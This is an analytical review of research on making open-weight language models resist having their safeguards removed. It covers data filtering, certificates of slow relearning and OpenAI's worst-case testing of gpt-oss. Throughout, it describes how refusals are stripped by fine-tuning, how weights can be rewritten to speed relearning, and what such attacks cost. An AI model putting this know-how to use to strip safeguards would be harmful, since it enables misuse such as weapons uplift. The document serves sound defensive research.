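Casper and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and judged that the best methods withstand "around several hundred steps" of fine-tuning when outsiders test them, although their developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. They add that methods that last long tend to seriously damage the model's knowledge and fluency. The estimate describes the best results that outsiders had confirmed, so a new defence may not do as well. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), gave protection that lasted much longer,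 up to 10,000 steps.

Many tests check the model only before and after an attack. A model that scores low after 1,000 steps may have been dangerous at step 200, before further training broke it, and an attacker would have stopped at step 200. *TamperTest*, a newer testing framework, therefore measures the model throughout fine-tuning.

All these numbers concern fine-tuning. Other kinds of changes fall outside TAR's threat model, and *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that they have defeated similar defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore calls resistance to fine-tuning alone an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

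### What a step budget costs an attacker

The cost of a fine-tuning step depends on the size of the model and how much text each update uses. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200 on a model with 7 billion weights. At 2 cents a step, 500 steps would cost about $10. An attacker who had to try 40 combinations of settings, in runs of 500 steps each, would pay about $400.

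Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated threat model to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The comparison shows how to state a claim clearly, since the rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. It is less useful for judging how much protection the delay provides. Delaying a burglar helps because someone may arrive, but nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded file at home, and that person can work on several copies at once.

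The cost of removing a restriction also falls after release. The forum post uses estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that, each year, hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3. Together, these cut the cost by a factor of 4.2 a year. For the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years, it would have to start at about $27,000 if only hardware improves (10,000 × 1.4³), or about $740,000 at the combined rate (10,000 × 4.2³).

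The higher figure is probably too pessimistic for a file that already exists. The factor of 3 is how much cheaper it gets to train a new model to the same standard. Cheaper training lowers the maximum value of a restriction, but it doesn't directly reduce the cost of running 10,000 steps on an old model. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the $200 estimate.

Larger models might be better protected, because each fine-tuning step costs more. If the total cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, $200 at 7 billion weights would become $20,000 at 700 billion. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so an attacker might need fewer steps. The post's author found no published measurements of how resistance changes with size for any method. In Hossain and colleagues' results for models without special protection, size alone didn't help. After fine-tuning on 64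 harmful examples, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

### Whether steps, data or skill is the real limit

Neither the number of steps nor the cost seems likely to stop anyone seriously trying to build a weapon. The forum post similarly argues that people who can pay for laboratory work are unlikely to give up over a $10,000 computing bill.

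Getting training data could be a more serious obstacle for attackers. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this holds attackers back, and most testers assume that the attacker has enough data. For TAR, it looks fairly clear that data is not much of an obstacle, at least in biosecurity. Much of the forbidden text in the tests came from public collections, and Qi and colleagues recovered most of the score without using the forbidden text at all. Data should matter more when a model has never had the knowledge, since the attacker then has to supply it.

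The skill needed to fine-tune the TAR model probably protected it more than the number of training steps or the amount of data needed. An attacker using the original settings could fail several times without knowing why. Qi and colleagues succeeded reliably because they examined the first few steps of training and saw what was going wrong. Someone who had never trained a model might not think to check those steps.

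But a lack of skill won't stop people for long, because once researchers have published settings that work, others can copy them. The forum post adds that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering, which leaves cost as the main barrier. Many people can also skip the fine-tuning by downloading a copy that someone else has already modified.

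## A language model never shown the dangerous material

The knowledge TAR was meant to remove seems to have stayed in the weights. A publisher can try to avoid this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on filtered data, then tried to teach them the excluded material.

In O'Brien and colleagues' threat model, the publisher wants a model that lacks knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon but is as good as before at everything else. The publisher controls the training text before release. After release, users can change any weight, interfere with the model's internal activity while it runs, write any prompt and give the model documents to read. The threat model sets no limit on the number of fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues tested up to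 10,000 and concede that this isn't much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run a few thousand. They expect attackers to be limited by a lack of good training data rather than by the number of steps they can run.

### How the filter works and what it costs

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of web documents, so the filter has two automatic stages.

1. Software searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92 percent of documents pass this way.
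2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents that score above a threshold are left out.

The word search takes very little computing, and the classifier, which takes more, runs on only about one document in twelve. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors and added 0.83 percent to the computing needed for training.

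The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that contain words like "pathogen". A stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word search flags. This removes 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. A looser version uses the classifier only in the final phase, where it removes 5 percent of documents.

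Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of the permitted text more than once to reach that total. They otherwise match the unfiltered model, so the comparison is cleaner than most in this field.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP, the test used in the TAR experiments, but found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model is shown each option separately, and the one it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing scores about 25 percent on both tests.

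| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering did almost no damage to general ability. Nearly all of the apparent improvement under the looser filter comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

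The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of biology. To save money, O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50 percent on the standard version of the test. It scored only 8 to 12 percentage points higher than the filtered models, so the experiment shows that filtering can keep a small amount of knowledge out of a model with modest abilities.

Results from smaller models suggest that the effect of filtering grows with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the largest size, removing documents left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing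 power. Removing only the words and phrases left it as good as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents used to build the blocklist. Each attack made two passes over the documents, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran it four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA.

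O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity. The filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison but one, and they reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. The difference was clearest when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change.

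Rosati, Zeng and colleagues got a much smaller number of steps with the strictly filtered model. At a learning rate of 0.00003, it reached 60 percent on the biology questions after about 126 steps. At 0.00001, it was still at 48 percent after 510 steps. TAR, on a different base model, lasted 66 steps at both rates. The 126 steps and the 10,000 aren't quite comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues used harder versions of the test. A score of 60 percent is also well above the unfiltered model's score at release, so part of the gain probably came from getting better at the test rather than learning biology.

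The 10,000 steps may cost even less than the $200 that the Effective Altruism Forum post estimated. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run takes close to ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs about $50. It puts the cost of undoing the filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

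Maiwald and colleagues also filtered the training data of protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins instead of words. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at predicting viral sequences and hardly affected their predictions of other sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. It cost more for larger models, but only $47 to $79 for the largest, which had 3 billion weights. They conclude that filtering is not a durable defense against someone with the relevant data and a small budget.

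### When the user supplies the facts

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. They asked the questions once without the abstract and once with it.

The filtered models did well when given the abstract, which is unsurprising because the filter is meant to preserve general skills such as finding an answer in a passage. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract contained the answer, so the two methods partly cover each other's weaknesses. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract, no combination of defences withstood the attack.

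They point out that someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That is a fair reply for these questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. But a filtered model that reads well might still be of real help to a user who has collected fifty papers and can't follow them, and the test doesn't cover that case.

### The argument for filtering

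The case for filtering over refusals has four premises.

1. A user can't uncover knowledge that the model never learned.
2. A model trained on filtered text has not learned the withheld knowledge.
3. To add that knowledge, the user has to supply data and training.
4. Supplying them is harder than removing refusals from a model that already has the knowledge.

If all four hold, filtering gives better protection than refusals.

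It is close to true by definition that nobody can uncover what a model never learned, and the test with Wikipedia articles is consistent with this. But a filtered model may still have learned the material, because filters miss documents and a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A model may also work out some of the withheld facts from permitted science, and a more capable model should be better at this.

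Retrieval weakens the third premise, because a user who puts the facts in the prompt needs data but no training. Good data may still be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues report that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, and suggest that a good training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. But the $200,000 also covered writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much data quality matters.

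The evidence for the last premise is fairly good, though the size of the advantage varies a lot. Rathi and Radford also tried removing medical knowledge after training, with a method much like TAR's first stage. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing this removal, which is a small advantage, while undoing the filtering of individual words and phrases took 13 times as many. Refusals are weaker still, since a few dozen harmful examples are often enough to remove them.

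The argument applies only to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be rude or go along with a harmful request. A publisher who worries about behaviour would still need to train the model to refuse. Filtering and refusal training can work together, at least in small models. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with medical words and phrases filtered out of its training data refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary questions.

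### Whether missing information guarantees slow relearning

The argument assumes that a model with less information about a subject will take longer to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned this in October 2026. They accept that filtering can remove information, but deny that this guarantees anything about how quickly a model will learn it.

Their hitting time is the number of updates an attack needs to bring the loss on the harmful task down to a chosen target:

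τ = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ ε.

Here θ_t is the model's weights after t updates, L is the loss on the attacker's data, and ε is the target loss. If the attack involves chance, L is an average. A certificate is a lower bound on the hitting time that holds for every permitted attack, like the B in B ≤ min N(a), but the publisher must be able to calculate it from some property of the released model, in this case how much information the weights contain about the harmful data.

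The measure here is mutual information, which is how much someone could learn about one thing by examining another. If the filter removes every document in a harmful collection, someone examining the weights can learn nothing about which documents were in it, so the mutual information is zero. The model may still have learned a good deal about the subject from other sources.

A model with a single weight θ shows how information and hitting time can diverge. The weight is also the model's prediction, and the loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the right answer. The model starts at θ = 0 and trains on ten examples, with one update for each. Nine are harmless and have the answer 0. The harmful one has the answer 1 or −1 with equal probability; suppose it is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves θ halfway to the right answer.

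If the harmful example comes last, θ stays at 0 for nine updates and then moves to 0.5, so the loss on the harmful example is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. If it comes first, θ moves to 0.5 and each of the nine harmless examples then halves it, leaving θ at about 0.001 and the loss at about 0.499.

The two models contain the same information. In both, a positive θ means the harmful answer was 1, and a negative θ would have meant −1. An attacker fine-tunes each model on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss reaches 0.01. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, which multiplies the loss by 0.9² = 0.81.

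| Harmful example in training | Information about the answer | Loss at release | Updates to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen last | complete | 0.125 | 12 |
| Seen first | complete | 0.499 | 19 |
| Never seen | none | 0.5 | 19 |

The last row follows from the same formula, which gives the same recovery time for a model trained on the example first and a model never trained on it, even though only the former contains the answer.

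This example doesn't count against filtering, because the model that never saw the harmful answer is as slow to learn it as any other. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give another example, in which missing information provides no protection. Each input X is 1 or −1, the right answer is X itself, and the model predicts a × X. The publisher releases it with a = 0, so it predicts 0 for every input and contains no information about the task. One update with a step size of 1 changes a to 1, which makes every prediction correct. Any certificate based only on how much information a model has about the task must cover this model too, so it can never guarantee that learning the task takes more than one update.

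### The same model stored in different weights

Different weights can also produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose a model predicts a × b × X. It gives 0 for every input if a = 0 and b = 1, and also if both are 0, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by using them. But one update of the kind just described is enough for the first version to learn the right answer. The second never learns, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are 0.

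A large language model also has many equivalent sets of weights, some faster to fine-tune than others. Switching between them changes neither the model's answers nor the information it contains, so a certificate based on information must give the same number for all of them. That number can't exceed the hitting time of the set that is fastest to fine-tune. Attackers can make the switch themselves, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues describe a way to do it without data or training.

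They tried it on the unfiltered and strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning each version for 293 updates on biology test questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
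| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rewriting, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one did. The unfiltered model, rewritten the other way, looked more resistant than the filtered one without losing any knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested a very small model that they had trained to lose a capability. In a single run, rewriting reduced the number of updates needed to relearn that capability from 280 to 25.

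The paper says at one point that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once an attacker can rewrite the weights. Its discussion more cautiously describes the result as a limit on what filtering can guarantee, not on its usefulness, and the evidence supports this more cautious reading.

The three runs used the same learning rate and 293 updates each, and differed only in the order of the training questions. The attack used 1,173 multiple-choice questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of scientific text. A model can improve on such questions by learning how the test works. The filtered model scored 45.3 percent on held-out questions, which is about what always choosing the longest answer scores on the full test, so its score may reflect very little knowledge of biology.

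The held-out results are also less dramatic than the training results. Rewriting closed a little over half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. The remaining gap of six percentage points is only six of the 100 held-out questions, too few to show whether filtering still had any advantage.

A more serious problem is that the researchers compared a rewritten filtered model with an unfiltered one as released, without trying to speed up the unfiltered model. An attacker can rewrite either, so a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each, and filtering might still show an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

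### The condition number of the loss

A certificate would need some property of the model that controls how fast it learns. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a property for a simple class of models. Two of the researchers also wrote IMMA, the defence for image models.

The loss can be pictured as a valley, with the best weights at the lowest point. If the valley is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting on the steep sides, and small steps make slow progress along the flat floor. The condition number κ is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. For a bowl-shaped loss, with w_t the weights after t updates and w* the best weights,

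‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖².

With κ = 10, this guarantees that the squared distance to the best weights falls to 1 percent of its starting value within 44 updates. With κ = 1,000, it guarantees the same reduction within about 4,600 updates.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if it makes κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be without the model, does not make κ larger for the permitted task, and still performs the permitted task well. In a test on house prices, their method multiplied κ by about 19 for the task they labelled harmful and cut it to about 5 percent of its original value for the permitted task.

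The theory covers only published models that do linear arithmetic on their inputs, and only users who leave the model unchanged, add one linear layer on top and train that layer by gradient descent on a squared error. Even in this setting, if the directions in which the harmful and permitted data vary most are the same, in the same order, no model can slow down training on one task and speed it up on the other. Dangerous biology may resemble ordinary biology too closely for immunization to work, though nobody has tested that.

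Zheng and colleagues also tried the method on two deep image classifiers, which the theory doesn't cover, and it raised κ for the harmful task in both. When the harmful task was recognising makes of car, one classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 68.2 to 62.4 percent, while the other's rose slightly.

Even in the linear case, a large κ doesn't guarantee that an attacker will learn slowly. The inequality is only an upper bound on the attacker's distance from the goal, so when κ is large, fast learning is no longer guaranteed but is still possible. The attacker also doesn't need gradient descent, because with a squared error there is an exact formula for the best final layer. And since the definition requires the harmful task to be harder with the published model than without it, an attacker in the linear setting would do better to discard the model and train on the raw inputs.

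Changing the optimizer can weaken a defense against relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method for delaying relearning that is based on plain gradient descent. A protected image model retrained with Adam, a much more common optimizer, was about as vulnerable as models protected by existing methods.

### Making a filtered model slower to relearn

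O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by having a language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors, then training their own model on the results. This slightly slowed relearning, but the false documents often raised the model's biology score. The researchers suspect that training on any text that sounded like biology made the model better at guessing the answers.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with a simpler idea in *DETER*. They again used medicine as the stand-in for dangerous material and removed the documents most related to it, up to a fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

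They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one, using whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. For models with about 1 billion weights, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens to undo filtering alone. That is roughly the length of a novel, and the models had trained on about 20 billion tokens. With the reverse steps added, the attacker needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The reverse steps multiplied the number of tokens needed by 3 in the smallest models, and this factor grew with model size. Adding them reduced general ability only slightly.

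The 0.10 million tokens are far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but predicting medical papers is easier than answering expert questions, because a model can improve its predictions by learning vocabulary and style.

Glarou and Jaggi compared two models that did their ordinary training on the same filtered text. One was also trained in reverse on some of the forbidden medical documents, and it took longer to learn medicine despite its greater exposure to the subject. A publisher who wants to slow relearning may therefore do better to train against the dangerous material than only to leave it out. But the extra resistance depends on how training set the weights, and an attacker who can change them might be able to remove some of it.

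## A publisher that assumes its restrictions will be removed

A publisher can also assume that users will remove any restriction it builds in, and ask how much harm the model could do without one. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the company made the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models that were already available.

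### What the threat model grants the user

The attacker in this threat model understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, about 5,000 times the $200 estimated in the Effective Altruism Forum post for 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The attacker also has good software for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

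The model's refusals were easy to remove with some further training, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. Wallace and colleagues expect some attackers to go further and train the model in a dangerous subject. They add that people could do this unintentionally by fine-tuning a model to be better at science or computer security.

The threat model assumes that the restriction will fail, so breaking the restriction can't refute OpenAI's claim. Someone could refute it by eliciting much more capability from gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

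The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" on its scale of severe risks. In biology, a "High" rating means a model could give a novice enough help to create a known biological threat.

### The biology tests

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on questions from public and internal collections, letting it search the web as it worked. They think some of this material took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. They then gave the model four tests of their own and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Most questions in their own tests were harmless but covered skills an attacker would also need. For one new test, biologists with doctorates wrote up laboratory procedures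 that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | one point better | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of an attack | worse | no clear difference from all three |
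| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | worse | clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | about the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the estimated expert score of 20 percent. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill.

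The last column probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models. The closest match to how they ran those models was the released gpt-oss without web access, and on most tests another open model already scored at or near its level.

The comparison with o3 is less reliable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so an attacker might get better results from the model than they did. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model, though it had SecureBio run some of the tests.

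### The cybersecurity tests

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and tested it on a separate set at professional level. Its score rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where none succeeded without hints.

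The released gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so removing its refusals did not improve its performance. Most of its failures had little to do with security. For example, it managed its time badly or gave up too soon on approaches that were working.

An attacker can also try many times, like the THEMIS user who generates images all night. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computer, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

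### Using half as much biology data

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous text and cutting several biology-related collections roughly in half. To test whether the cut mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology.

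Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which filtering was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on how a publisher filters. The result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filter was meant to remove all the relevant documents, because a model trained on half of a large collection can still learn most of what is in it. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways, so this comparison was much less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

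Halving the data made little difference, which Wallace and colleagues see as a possible benefit because an attacker might not gain much by restoring the other half. They didn't test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents as something that might have made the model more dangerous.

### The argument from alternatives

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly expand what people could do in biology with open models, but not substantially. They say this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how much a model adds to what people can already do, because the company could do so little about gpt-oss after releasing it.

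The argument has four premises.

1. People who would misuse the new model can already get other open models.
2. With all restrictions removed, the new model is not much better at dangerous tasks than the best of those.
3. The new model therefore gives these people little ability that they didn't have before.
4. A release that gives people little new ability adds little risk.

The first premise is hard to dispute once a comparable model has been released, since nobody can recall the copies. But a publisher can't rely on that premise if its model is clearly more dangerous than every earlier open model.

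This could soon matter in cybersecurity. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report put open models less than a year behind closed ones. If that is still true, and applies to cybersecurity, an open model of similar ability would appear by about April 2027. Its publisher could not defend the release by arguing that similar open models were already available, but later publishers could.

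The second premise depends on what the tests measure. Wallace and colleagues point out that two models with the same score may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, or in how often they make things up. For example, Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes an open model with 975 billion weights that needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, even when compressed. A model with the same scores but small enough to run on a laptop could add risk because far more people could use it.

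### How small additions accumulate

Even if every release adds little, a series of them can add a lot. Suppose the best open model scores c on some dangerous skill, and publishers release a model whenever it scores no more than d points above the best one available. After n releases, the best score can be as high as

c + n · d.

If c is 40 and d is 3, ten releases could raise c to 70, and each publisher could truthfully say that its model had added only three points. Some of OpenAI's tests had a margin of error of several points, so a publisher might not be able to detect a three-point increase.

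The standard of comparison is already rising quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 31 points on an index of general ability in November 2026, 18 more than its predecessor, released in July. The index doesn't measure dangerous skills, but a model that is better at science and programming is probably more useful to an attacker.

Open releases also help produce later ones. Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The model card also compares Inkling with Kimi K2.5, among other open models. A publisher that takes the available models as given therefore leaves out part of its own effect, because its model may help others build the next one.

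Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could carry open models past a fixed level of danger unnoticed, so they recommend also judging each model against such a level. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss met both standards, since the fine-tuned model was close to existing open models and on average below o3, which was below High. The comparison with o3 would still have set a limit if the other open models had been more dangerous.

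### Using two models together

The argument also treats models as substitutes, as if an attacker would pick the best one and use it alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume instead that the attacker has a weak model that refuses nothing and a strong model with safeguards, and uses both. They define the uplift from the strong model on a set of harmful tasks T as

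Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here r_attack is the share of the tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes by itself.

This definition measures what the strong, guarded model contributes. The publisher of an open model instead needs to know how much more the pair could do if the publisher's model replaced the weak one. If the strong model does nearly all the difficult work, the replacement changes little and the argument from alternatives holds. But if the weak model limits what the pair can do, a modest improvement in open models could matter more than their individual scores suggest.

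OpenAI's tests don't show how much an attacker could gain by combining gpt-oss with a guarded closed model. The researchers used o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a guarded closed model, but they scored it separately from gpt-oss. They list combining gpt-oss with other language models among the changes that might have improved its results.

### How the gap grows with model size

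The second premise concerns models without their restrictions, so tests of the released version are not enough to support it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide software that tests a model before and after removing its safeguards. They estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

effective capability = accuracy × compliance.

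Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in the TAR experiments. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the model's effective capability without safeguards minus its effective capability with them.

The tests covered five Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55 to 85 percent, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous biology requests. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent.

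For illustration, suppose compliance rises from 5 to 95 percent in both the smallest and the largest model.

| Model | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Someone who tested only the released versions would find almost no difference between the two models, because both refuse nearly everything. The larger model contains much more information, but this shows only when it stops refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen-2.5 models, which had up to 72 billion weights.

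Multiplying accuracy by compliance makes small models look more dangerous than they are. At 95 percent compliance, even a model that guessed at random among the four options would have an effective capability of 0.24. The smallest model's 55 percent accuracy is not far above the 46 percent that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest answer. Small and large models probably differ more in knowledge than in these scores.

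The two numbers also come from different sets of questions. The accuracy questions are mostly harmless, while the compliance questions openly ask for help with weapons. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product of the two numbers will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions. They checked only two families of models, both with ordinary refusal training. A model trained on filtered data might have a smaller gap, since it would have less knowledge to withhold.

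Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality scores of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models. Another removal method left quality almost unchanged, so a publisher can't rely on this damage for protection.

### What publishers report

Few publishers have released results of this kind. Dombrowski and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. Alibaba had published a short evaluation of how often Qwen-2.5 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. Casper and colleagues knew of such tests for only one of the leading open models of 2025, gpt-oss. They warn that without common tests of this kind, publishers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary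 evaluations.

Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is a later example. The company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines also made versions of the model with refusals suppressed, to estimate what it could do without safeguards. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

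This is the argument from alternatives again, with less published evidence than OpenAI gave. The model card lists scores for how well the released Inkling refuses harmful requests, a behavior that users can remove. On one test it scored 78.0 percent, the highest of the six open models listed. But neither the card nor the July article gives scores for the versions without refusals, so outsiders can't check how close those versions came to other open models.

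Thinking Machines agrees that it isn't enough to show that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing capabilities easier to use, for example because people can customise it or because it handles images and sound. This accounts for the fact that two models with equal scores can differ in usefulness. But it doesn't address accumulation, because the company still compared Inkling with what was already available, and its published conclusion includes no fixed level of danger that would have stopped the release.

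The model card reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that users phrase indirectly or as role-play. It advises companies that build on the model to add filters. Filters would help protect a public chatbot, but they wouldn't help against an attacker who downloads the weights.

### Releasing a model in stages

A publisher can delay losing control of a model. Thinking Machines proposes giving a limited group access through an API first, then opening the API to the public with monitoring, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before releasing the weights, the company can let users fine-tune the model on its own machines, which gives them much of what they want from open weights while the company can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Özcan and colleagues similarly want publishers to open a model only when they have credible evidence that they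 can mitigate its risks.

The early stages let the publisher learn how people misuse the model while it can still change its plans, and give people who defend computer systems time to prepare. For example, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a publisher may not want to restrict harmful fine-tuning during a trial, so that it can see how people would realistically misuse the model. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their activity. But those who expect the weights to be released soon can wait and fine-tune the model in private, so a trial is likely to reveal more about careless users than about patient attackers.

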